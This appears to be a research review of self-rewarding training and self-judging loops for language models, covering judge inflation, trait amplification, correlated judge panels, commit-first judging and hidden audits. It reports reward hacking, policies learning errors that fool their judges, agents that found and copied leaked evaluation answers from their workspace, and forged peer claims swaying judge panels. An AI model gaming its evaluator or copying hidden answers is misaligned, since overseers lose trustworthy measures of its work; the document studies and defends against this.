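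The rater also checked 50 translations from each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end, and Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The translations had not measurably improved, though they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency. Among Llama 2 models, the overrating levelled off after the fifth round at 70 billion parameters but kept growing at 7 and 13 billion.

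Part of this growth follows from the procedure. The model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one, so its score could rise but not fall. If the score rose and the translation did not get better, the overrating grew.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds, acting as both author and judge. They also hired people to score every version by the same criteria. The judge's scores rose, while people's scores stagnated and then dipped in the last version. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

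The researchers then gave the essays to a copy of the judge that saw one version at a time, without the earlier discussion. Its scores stayed close to people's. The inflation also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the editing history. So GPT-3.5 could judge these essays reasonably well, and the shared conversation seems to have inflated its scores. With GPT-4 the inflation was milder, and the scores people gave rose again in the later versions, which is one of the few signs of recovery in any of these studies.

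These results may not carry over to training, because revision does not change the model's parameters. The next essay starts with the same author and judge as before. Training changes the parameters, so a mistake rewarded on one question can appear in answers to others, and it is still there when the next round begins. The judge in a training loop is also normally given each answer without the history of earlier rounds, like the separate copy in Pan and colleagues' test, so the cause they identified would be absent.

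Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested the selection step alone, without training. They had Llama 2 7B translate each sentence several times and pick the translation it rated highest. The model overrated a single translation by 8.8 points and its top choice of 32 by 20.9. They expect training on these choices to increase the bias further, but they did not test this. Without training, a second choice from 32 new translations would have the same bias as the first.

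### Copying a trait without strengthening it

The most direct evidence against compounding comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing, like pressing a lift's call button a second time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave models a trait, trained each new model on the previous one's outputs, and measured whether the trait got stronger.

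The seven traits were: a mystical, effusive tone called "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, whose examples include reckless financial advice. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model that had it.

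In the simplest version, each new model learned to imitate its predecessor's replies to requests for advice. Every cycle started from the original model, so the trait could pass to the next model only through those replies. The trait usually persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 replies per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some runs the trait lasted 20 cycles without growing stronger.

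The exceptions often disappeared when the setup or random seeds changed. The lucky trait grew when Roe and colleagues planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 replies per cycle. With 26 examples, it dropped almost to zero by the sixth cycle. They also repeated some of the runs that showed growth, using the same first model and new random seeds. Lucky grew again in none of ten repeats, and sycophancy in five of ten. When they retrained the first model as well, the growth did not return.

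A second version tested three of the traits using free-form documents instead of replies. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. When a trait grew in these two versions, the text usually became incoherent too, and one model ended up repeating lucky emojis.

Roe and colleagues got a different result from preference training. They used DPO, with the latest model's response as preferred and the original model's as dispreferred. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the lucky and bliss traits grew across a wide range of settings, and in some runs they reached an extreme. The text remained fairly coherent, though sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits grew only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then they stopped growing after the second cycle.

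These results fit the selection rule. No judge filtered the text in the imitation experiments, so every kind of reply was equally likely to enter the next round, and under the rule their shares should change only by chance. Chance matters more in a sample of 30 replies than in one of 1,000, which would explain why growth appeared in small samples and seldom recurred. In the preference experiments, the trait was the main difference between the two responses in each pair, so training rewarded it directly, much as a judge that preferred an error to a correct answer would reward the error.

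The restarts also affect the penalty for moving away from a reference model. In Roe and colleagues' continual version, the reference was the model from the previous cycle, so each cycle could move the policy further. Yuan and colleagues' loop and the one in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also continue from the previous model, which puts them in the riskier group. But both responses in their pairs come from the current policy, so an error becomes more common only if the judge favours it.

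The study therefore refutes the idea that training on a model's own text is enough to make its faults keep growing over many rounds. It is weaker evidence about blind spots, because a trait such as superstitious optimism is a matter of tone, and no judge had to accept a wrong answer. Roe and colleagues also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. Chauhan and colleagues' code experiment came closer to testing a blind spot, and the planted misreading grew in two runs and shrank somewhat in two others.

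### Apparent changes in a model that never trained

Any claim of drift depends on testing a model repeatedly, and the results vary even when the model has not changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with no further training, the same 200 competition problems twice. The model always picked the most probable token, so in principle its answers should have matched. On the second run, however, it failed nine problems it had solved the first time and solved six it had failed. In a paper about self-training, this would look like the model had forgotten more than it had learned.

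Most of the changed verdicts came from processing many requests together (batching), which can alter the output slightly. When Xu, Yan and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4 out of 200.

Claims that a model has learned to solve new problems are just as vulnerable to chance. A common test counts a problem as new if the untrained model never solved it in a set number of attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. When the untrained model was compared with itself using 128 attempts, the test counted 7 of the 25 hard problems it had not solved before (28%) as new, though it had solved each only once, by luck. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter test still counted 5.8% of previously unsolved problems as new.

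The remedy is to evaluate an untrained model the same way and trust only changes that are clearly larger than the changes in its scores. Xu, Yan and colleagues also recommend using many attempts to estimate how often the model solves each problem, recording the length of its answers, and training with at least three random seeds. With different seeds, three runs of training on majority votes changed accuracy on a hard exam by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

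A model was trained for three rounds and tested on 1,163 problems chosen because it solved them only some of the time. Training on majority votes turned 88 of these from solved to unsolved, compared with about 8 for the untrained model, a difference far too large to be noise. Training on answers checked against a key did the same to 106 problems, even as average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. A faulty judge can't explain those 106 losses, since the key decided which answers to keep. Researchers who find lost abilities after self-rewarding training therefore need a comparison with training on true labels before they blame the judge.

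One run shows why the loop's own signal cannot replace such checks. The model was trained by reinforcement learning on majority votes. Between two rounds, the votes became more unanimous and their accuracy rose from 78% to 85%. Over the same period, the share of the model's test answers that reached the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, as the model collapsed into endless repetition. All three seeds collapsed this way, after one, two and three updates.

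Noise can even produce what looks like steady progress. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, keeping the best of four rewrites whenever it beat the current version on a small set of questions. The parameters never changed, and the scores came from known answers, so there was no judge to fool, but luck alone was enough to produce apparent gains. If four rewrites would all score 50% in the long run, the best of them will average about 63% on a set of 16 questions, and the loop will record a gain.

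When the loop reused the same 16 questions in every round, its final score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The gap built up over the first few rounds, so a graph of the loop's own scores would have looked like learning. Testing the first and the current instructions on 64 questions that the loop never used removed the bias on average, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. Qi and colleagues' 44.1% may be inflated for the same reason, because it was the best of several settings.

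By these standards, the jump in Zhou's acceptance rate is well supported, because it was large and recurred with three seeds. The flat accuracy over five rounds is less certain, because 128 questions are too few to rule out a slow decline. Yuan and colleagues' last gain in judging, 1.3 points on about 190 instructions, could easily be noise. Some of the swings in the meta-rewarding judge's agreement with people could also be noise. Scoring the same instructions several times with an unchanged judge would show how much scores vary by chance.

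## Whether a more independent judge sees more

Zhou's GSM8K experiment used one model as both policy and judge, so the obvious fix is a more independent judge. A judge can be independent of the policy, meaning it is a different model, or independent of the candidate solution, meaning it works out its own answer before using the one it is judging. A Llama model that reads and scores Qwen's solution is independent only of the policy, while a Qwen model that solves the problem afresh and compares the results is independent only of the candidate.

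### Judges from other families

Zhou had other models judge the answers that Qwen3-4B gave before and after self-rewarding training, to test whether judges more independent of the policy detect more errors. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
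| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Llama seems to have held up best, but its acceptance rate for correct answers fell from 75% to 65%, so after training it could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The panel that required all three families to agree did hardly better than Llama alone, even in its best run. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training.

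Replacing Qwen with Llama as the judge during training helped somewhat. The judge–truth gap for a Qwen policy ended at about 40 points, compared with 61 when Qwen judged itself on the same 128 questions. When the three-family panel supplied the rewards, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in true accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. That is more than the 77% it reached when the policy trained against itself alone, although Zhou measured the two figures on different sets of questions. Qwen3-14B is also related to the policy, so a judge from an unrelated family might have accepted fewer wrong answers.

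Outside judges are more useful for errors that no policy has been trained to make convincing. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check each other's solutions. Like Song and colleagues' generation–verification gap, their *verifier gain* measures how much accuracy rises from keeping only the solutions the judge accepts.

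The gain was largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Training for reasoning made models better at checking other families' solutions and worse at checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model which already rechecks its work while solving has little to gain from checking it again. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, but in 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

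Zhou's results on code, which involved no training, also favour outside judges. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs, Gemma 3 12B accepted 60.0% of them and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%. Only 16.4% passed all three judges. A panel like this would be an improvement at the start of a training loop, but the GSM8K results suggest that much of the advantage disappears once a policy trains against the panel.

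### Why a vote cannot remove a shared blind spot

Zhou offers a mathematical explanation for the panel's failure. Let $s$ stand for how plausible a wrong answer looks, and $q_i(s)$ for the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. The argument assumes that every judge responds to the same $s$, that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as $s$ rises, and that the verdicts are otherwise independent. The false-positive rate of a panel that requires unanimity is then

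$$\text{FPR}_{\text{panel}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \;\geq\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}_s\big[q_i(s)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the product of the judges' separate false-positive rates, which is the panel's rate if the judges err independently.

Suppose that half of a policy's wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, and that within each kind, two judges independently accept 20% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the polished ones. Then 4% of the clumsy answers and 64% of the polished ones pass both judges, or 34% of wrong answers overall. Multiplying the judges' overall false-positive rates, which are 50% each, gives only 25%. If training then teaches the policy to polish every answer, 64% of its wrong answers will pass both judges.

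Changing the voting rule does not help. If one acceptance is enough, the pair accepts 36% of clumsy errors and 96% of polished ones. Zhou proves that under any rule where an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, making an answer more plausible never makes the panel less likely to accept it. Majority voting is one such rule. Zhou also proves that under these rules, the panel's acceptance rate approaches 100% wherever every judge's does.

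The proof depends heavily on the assumption of a single shared signal. Under that assumption, the result is close to the trivial fact that a panel can't reject what all its members accept. Zhou's data support the assumption only in part. The three judges' acceptances of wrong answers were positively correlated, at 0.29 to 0.38. They unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, but independent judges with the same acceptance rates would still have accepted about 497, or 47% of all the wrong answers. So the panel failed mainly because training had raised the rate at which each judge accepted wrong answers. Correlation among their verdicts on the trained policy's answers added only eight percentage points to the share accepted unanimously.

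The theorem also does not rule out a good panel. If one judge almost never accepts a wrong answer, however plausible, then a panel that includes it and requires unanimous acceptance will reject nearly all wrong answers. A judge that solves the problem itself might meet this condition.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Other researchers have measured how much independent information a panel contains. They use a formula from survey statistics, in which $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ the average correlation between their errors:

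$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this above about 2.6.

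The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, since errors were nearly as correlated across families (0.39) as within them (0.44). Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy expected from independent judges.

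Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these apparent errors may be defensible readings that the models happen to share. But Kohli found the same pattern on RewardBench, a set of paired responses with clearer right answers, where the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones.

Stronger judges are not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, because strong and weak models tend to fail on different questions.

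However, the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate. It was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number describes how much the judges' errors overlap and does not predict how accurate their vote will be. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. So a panel can still be worth using, but nine matching verdicts are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

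### Answering before judging

Independence from the candidate made a far larger difference in Zhou's experiments. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B accepted wrong answers from the trained policy under four sets of instructions. The middle two rows cover 128 questions, and the others cover the full test set.

| Instructions to the judge | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the answer shown | 90.6% |
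| Solve the problem independently, and reject if uncertain | 71.9% |
| Write down an answer first, then accept only a match | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the candidate, then accept only a match | 1.0% |

The third row is commit-first judging. The judge can see the candidate throughout, but it must write "My answer:" and a result before comparing that result with the candidate's. The second row shows that telling a judge to solve the problem is not enough. Commit-first judging also worked for Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

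There is a simple reason why matching limits the damage. Suppose the candidate is wrong and the judge accepts it only if it equals the judge's own answer. Then every time the judge accepts, its own answer must be wrong too. It can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails to solve the questions concerned:

$$\text{FPR} \leq 1 - \text{solving accuracy}$$

Accuracy here means the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong, which may be harder than average. Independence matters because a judge could copy the candidate's result and present it as its own. It would then find a match every time, and a developer could learn nothing about its verdicts from its accuracy when working alone.

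Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems, so the ceiling is 7%. The measured rate is lower because the judge and the policy seldom make the same mistake. On the shirt question, for example, a judge that wrongly answers €32 will still reject €48. The 71.9% in the second row is ten times the ceiling, so that judge can't have been comparing the candidate with an independent solution. Zhou proposes testing for deference by checking whether the rate exceeds the ceiling.

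Zhou then used the verdicts from the last row as the training reward, again with Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. In three runs of two rounds each, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With Gemma 3 12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge, it accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers. The judge–truth gap stayed near zero in all three of these runs, including two with seeds that had led to inflated scores when Gemma judged itself. The reward prevented the policy from learning to produce convincing errors, but accuracy did not improve in either set of short runs.

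### Whether the judge had more room to reason

The judge solves 93% of the problems and the policy only about 20%, even though they are the same model. The difference comes from the settings Zhou gave them. The policy could not use its reasoning mode, and ordinary verdicts were limited to 256 tokens. But in the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved the problems first had its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The judge in the main experiment almost certainly had similar settings, since Qwen3-4B could hardly have reached 93% without them.

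Unlike the ordinary judge, then, the commit-first judge had to produce its own answer and had enough room to reason its way there. The extra reasoning may account for some of the drop from 71.9% to 1.2%. Giving the ordinary judge the same reasoning mode and token limit would show how much.

If the judge had worked under the policy's restrictions, it would have solved about a fifth of the problems, and the ceiling on its false-positive rate would have been about 79% instead of 7%. The actual rate would probably have been well below 79%, because wrong answers vary, but a ceiling that high would not have ruled out frequent false positives.

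A developer who has enough compute to let the judge reason can usually let the policy reason too, which leaves less for the judge to correct. Extra reasoning gives a copy of the policy no advantage as a judge on problems that the model can't solve even with full reasoning.

The policy and the judge were more evenly matched in Zhou's code experiment, because the policy could reason at length when it wrote its programs. The judge again picked from 16 programs per problem, this time after committing to its own solution. The table shows by how much the share of chosen programs that the judge passed exceeded the share that passed the hidden tests.

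| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 points |

Committing first helped the 8-billion-parameter judge, but a gap of almost 23 points remained. It made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The bound does not strictly apply to these results, since two correct programs can look quite different and the judge has to decide whether they are equivalent. Requiring a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch of the algorithm produced much the same pattern.

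### When the judge makes the same mistake

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python programs per round for 12 rounds. The search scored each program by combining the judge's score with its results on visible tests, and used the best two to start the next round. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct. Neither model's parameters changed, so this was selection without training.

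One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged ranges that were only consecutive, such as 1–2 and 3–4. With ordinary judging, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The judge noticed the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave that as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, no faulty program scored highly in either run.

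The method backfired on the second task, parsing written durations. The number of high-scoring faulty programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed input and scored 0.667 on the hidden tests. In one of the two runs, the programs also settled at exactly 0.667, while their combined score was 0.99.

Gozel recommends first having the judge solve each task a few times and checking its solutions against hidden tests, a step that costs only pennies. In three tries, Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task. It solved the range task only once in three, yet commit-first judging worked perfectly there. The judge wrote a single solution at the start of each run, so luck probably contributed to this success. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the range task every time. Even with ordinary judging by Haiku, only 4 of the 96 programs scored highly but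 failed the hidden tests. The study covers four small tasks, only two of which left room for errors, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges. Still, the results agree with Zhou's finding for weak judges of code.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a similar dependence across 11 models and 21 tasks. A model's ability to answer a question was only weakly correlated with its ability to judge other answers to it. Letting the model use its own answer as a reference raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. This makes solving ability a better guide for choosing a judge, but a judge that can't solve the problem loses whatever chance it had of recognising a good answer.

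The worst case is a judge that is a copy of the policy and has no larger reasoning budget. Suppose both answer the shirt question with €48 in 50% of attempts, €50 in 30% and €32 in 20%. An answer of €48 then matches the judge's answer 50% of the time, while the correct answer, €50, matches it only 30% of the time. Each answer's average reward is its share of the model's own votes, as it is under the vote-share reward, so training with commit-first judging would favour €48.

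Commit-first judging therefore stops a judge from deferring to the policy's answer, but it doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem itself. If the policy reads "at most n" as "below n", as in Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, a judge with the same misreading will commit to the same wrong count and accept the policy's answer.

### Judging answers that cannot simply match

Commit-first judging also needs final answers that can be compared, such as whole numbers. Two good descriptions of a photograph may mention different things, so a judge can't require an exact match.

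Zou and colleagues, who studied the bias towards informative answers, had an image judge write its own answer first and use it as a reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% when the more informative answer was worse, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% when it was better. Overall accuracy dropped slightly, from 66.5% to 65.1%. The judge had begun to reject true details because its own answer did not mention them, and in one case it marked down an answer for correctly stating where a sign stood.

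Their alternative, BIRCH, builds a reference from the two candidate answers. The judge checks both against the image, corrects or removes whatever the image doesn't support, and merges the results. If an answer identifies an aeroplane as a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show the model, the judge writes "commercial airliner" in the reference instead. The judge then compares the original answers with this reference. The table gives GPT-4o's results.

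| Method | All comparisons | More informative answer is better | More informative answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

BIRCH was the best of the three methods on every measure, though its 45.3% is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. To get a detailed enough reference, it gives up independence from the candidate, so a false claim can survive the correction step and end up in the reference. It also depends on how well the judge interprets images. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a weaker vision model, improved only from 56.2% to 59.5%.

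Having the judge write an answer first also helps little if it can then ignore that answer. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, asked seven image judges about the detail on which two candidate answers disagreed, before showing them the candidates. Each judge was then shown its earlier reply when it gave its verdict. This changed accuracy by −0.15 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Zhou's rule left the judge less discretion, because it could accept only an answer that matched its own.

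Judges that share their views can also mislead each other. When Shu inserted a false statement and attributed it to another member of the panel, judges reversed about 35% of the verdicts they had got right on the larger of two datasets. Discarding any attributed statement that conflicted with the majority of the other judges' earlier, separate answers cut the net loss of accuracy from 20.3 points to 0.5. A panel's separate answers can therefore be useful evidence even when its members are easily swayed.

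### Pooling answers instead of verdicts

RLER, a method from Tan and colleagues, trains two or more policies side by side and bases their reward on their pooled answers. With two policies, each answers every question eight times, and a program counts all 16 answers together. If confidence in the pooled answers is high, the most common answer receives a large reward. If confidence is low, the method spreads the reward more evenly among the answers and trains on fewer of those that match the majority. Each policy learns from a different part of the question set, which helps keep the policies different from one another. At the end, the researchers merge the policies into a single model.

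On competition mathematics, RLER averaged 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for the best single-model method (from *Co-rewarding*) and 38.9% for training with true labels.

This is compatible with the failure of Zhou's panel because the two methods combine different things. Zhou's judges all read the same candidate, so one persuasive answer could mislead them all. In RLER, each policy answers without first seeing the others' answers, and polished writing doesn't help because the program counts only final results. Suppose the first policy answers the shirt question with €48 five times and €50 three times, and the second answers €50 five times, €32 twice and €48 once. The first policy alone would reward €48, but the pooled count favors €50 by eight votes to six.

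Pooling also accounts for much of the improvement on Tan and colleagues' artificial arithmetic problems. It raised the accuracy of majority-vote training from 57.4% to 67.6%. The full method reached 71.5%, still far below the 93.2% reached with true labels.

This is probably because the policies are not very independent. They all start from the same model and differ only through their later training. In the competition mathematics experiment, the pooled vote was about 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average policy at the start. By 40% of the way through training, this advantage had grown to 4.9 points, but it shrank to 2.1 points by the end. If the original model nearly always answers €48, the policies will begin with that answer, and pooling their votes will reward it.

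## Checks from outside the loop

A model that misreads "at most n" as "below n" cannot correct itself by voting or by commit-first judging. The correction has to come from an external check, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code, or a person who knows the subject. Some of these checks change what the model learns, while others only show that training has gone wrong.

### The hidden audit

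Zhou measured the gap between what the judge accepts and what is correct, using a procedure that any team with some checkable questions can copy. Before training starts, the team sets aside questions with an answer key. The key never appears in a prompt or affects a reward. After every round, the current policy answers the questions, the judge grades the answers without the key, and a program compares them with the key. The team records how many answers the judge accepts, how many are correct, and the judge's acceptance rates for right answers and for wrong ones.

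In the earlier example of a judge that prefers invisible errors, accuracy did not fall below its starting level until the sixth round. But in the first round, the judge–truth gap widened from 12 to 17 points and the false-positive rate rose from 44% to 83%. A team that ran the audit every round would have had five rounds' warning that it would have missed by tracking accuracy alone.

Asking the same questions each time also shows where new errors come from. After training, Zhou's three judges from different model families all accepted the policy's answers to 255 questions where they had not all accepted its answer before. For 117 of these questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer, so much of their shared blind spot was new.

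The size of the audit limits what it can detect. With 128 questions and an accuracy near 20%, chance can move the measured accuracy by about 7 points in either direction, compared with about 2 points for 1,319 questions. Even the smaller set can detect a 20-point jump in acceptance.

For loops that reward majority answers, He et al. make the same comparison between the average reward from the vote and the average reward an answer key would give. They treat a growing difference as a sign of reward hacking. They also count how many individual rewards are right. Most can be right even when the vote is wrong. If 3 of 16 answers agree on a wrong result and the other 13 are wrong in different ways, the vote rewards the 3 by mistake but correctly gives the other 13 no reward.

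An audit doesn't correct errors by itself, but a team can respond to it by stopping the run or going back to an earlier checkpoint. Picking the best of many checkpoints by their audit scores, however, brings back the selection bias that Hu and Tang measured. Keeping a second set of questions for the final measurement avoids this. An audit also covers only the kind of question it contains, so one made up of school arithmetic won't reveal that a judge has started to accept invented quotations in essays.

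### Keeping the answers out of reach

The audit doesn't work if the policy can find the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops in which a model rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The parameters never change, so these loops can show how selection exploits a faulty score but not what training would do. In early runs, the agents under test could read files in their workspace, including the results of earlier evaluations. They found the expected answers there and copied them. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract tasks, but 68.1% when Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them.

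A badly written test case exposed the cheating. It required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which nobody would do after an honest reading of the contract. Wahi now plants one such impossible case in each set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This takes almost no effort, but it only detects leaked answers and would miss a judge that mistakenly accepts €48 as the price of the shirt.

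Wahi also keeps some cases hidden from the models that propose changes. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of general improvement, though the rise on the hidden cases amounts to just two more passes. The other hidden sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

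### How many true labels a loop needs

An answer key can also supply the reward for some questions while the model's own votes supply it for the rest. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models this way on DAPO problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Parameters | Votes only | 20% true labels, random | 20% true labels, selected | All true labels |
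|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the questions did not help, but labelling a well-chosen fifth closed 55% to 88% of the gap between using votes and labelling every question, depending on the model. For the smallest model, labelling a selected 40% of the questions worked as well as labelling all of them.

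Random labels are inefficient because a label changes nothing when the vote is already right. When the vote is wrong, the value of the label depends on the other answers. Wang and colleagues measure this value as the distance between the advantages that the true label would give, $A$, and those that the vote gives, $\tilde{A}$:

$$\text{corrective advantage gap} = \|A - \tilde{A}\|_2$$

In the earlier example, ten of the 16 answers agreed on a wrong result and four were correct, which gives a gap of about 7.5. If those four had also been wrong, the gap would be 4, because the label could only take the reward away from the popular error, with no correct answer to reward. A label is therefore more useful on a question that the policy sometimes gets right.

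Calculating this gap requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict the gap from the policy's answers and internal activations. Their method uses true labels where the predicted gap is largest, keeps the votes predicted to be most reliable, and discards the remaining questions.

Discarding bad votes seems to matter about as much as obtaining labels. When the researchers used the true gap to choose the labels but kept all the remaining votes, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 35.0%. Several simpler ways of choosing labels worked better when the model trained on the labelled fifth alone than when it also trained on the votes. Most of these runs with both labels and votes eventually collapsed. The table probably understates the collapse, because the researchers said they aimed to maximise the accuracy of the best checkpoint.

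In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of labels and how they used the unlabelled questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on a similar group of mathematics benchmarks.

| Labelled questions | Unlabelled questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45,000 | 38.3% at best |
| 1,000 | None | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000, unselected | 39.2% to 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000, selected | 42.6% |
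| 4,000 | None | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000, selected | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | None | 45.5% |

Training on 1,000 labelled questions worked slightly better than training on 45,000 unlabelled ones. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions to the labelled set made almost no difference until the researchers selected which ones to use. Their method tracks how much the model's answers to each question agree with one another as training proceeds, and keeps the unlabelled questions for which this agreement changes in a similar way to the labelled ones.

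With 4,000 labels and selected extra questions that it labelled itself, the model did as well as with 45,000 labels. But 4,000 labels alone came within 2.4 points of that, so most of the reduction in labels comes from needing fewer than expected, and a smaller part comes from the self-labelled questions. The paper's table shows the fully labelled model ahead on two benchmarks, although the abstract claims a win over it on every one. *GeoMin* (2026), which also uses labelled examples to decide which self-rewards to trust, reports beating full supervision with 10% of the labels.

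*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers a reason why a few labels can help a lot. Each update combines many questions, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own answers account for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. In one model's first training batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them. Early in training, the votes moved the model in nearly the same direction as true labels would have. Training with true labels still gave better final results, so the match over a single update does not hold over a whole run.

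These studies measure average accuracy and do not track any particular misconception. If a model misreads "at most" and none of the labelled questions depends on that phrase, the labels may well leave the misreading in place.

### Filtering the tasks

In some loops, the model also writes the questions. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of self-made tasks for training matters more than the reward. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs and then predicted what they would print. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. A prediction earned its reward either by matching the true output or by agreeing with the model's other predictions.

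The researchers repeated the experiment in a programming language with 15 operations, in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number. The table shows final accuracy, given as a range where they ran two versions.

| Reward | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| True outputs | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60% to 63% |
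| True outputs | Off | Under 1% | 50% to 58% |
| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18% to 38% |

The Python results support their argument. With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding a match with the true output. Training collapsed without the filter, even when the reward used true outputs. In that case the model wrote programs whose output depended on chance details such as the order of a set, so the easiest way to earn the agreement reward was to settle on any shared answer.

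The results from the tiny language are less favourable. Once the filter was off, the model stayed near its starting level when the reward was based on true outputs, but got much worse when the reward was based on agreement.

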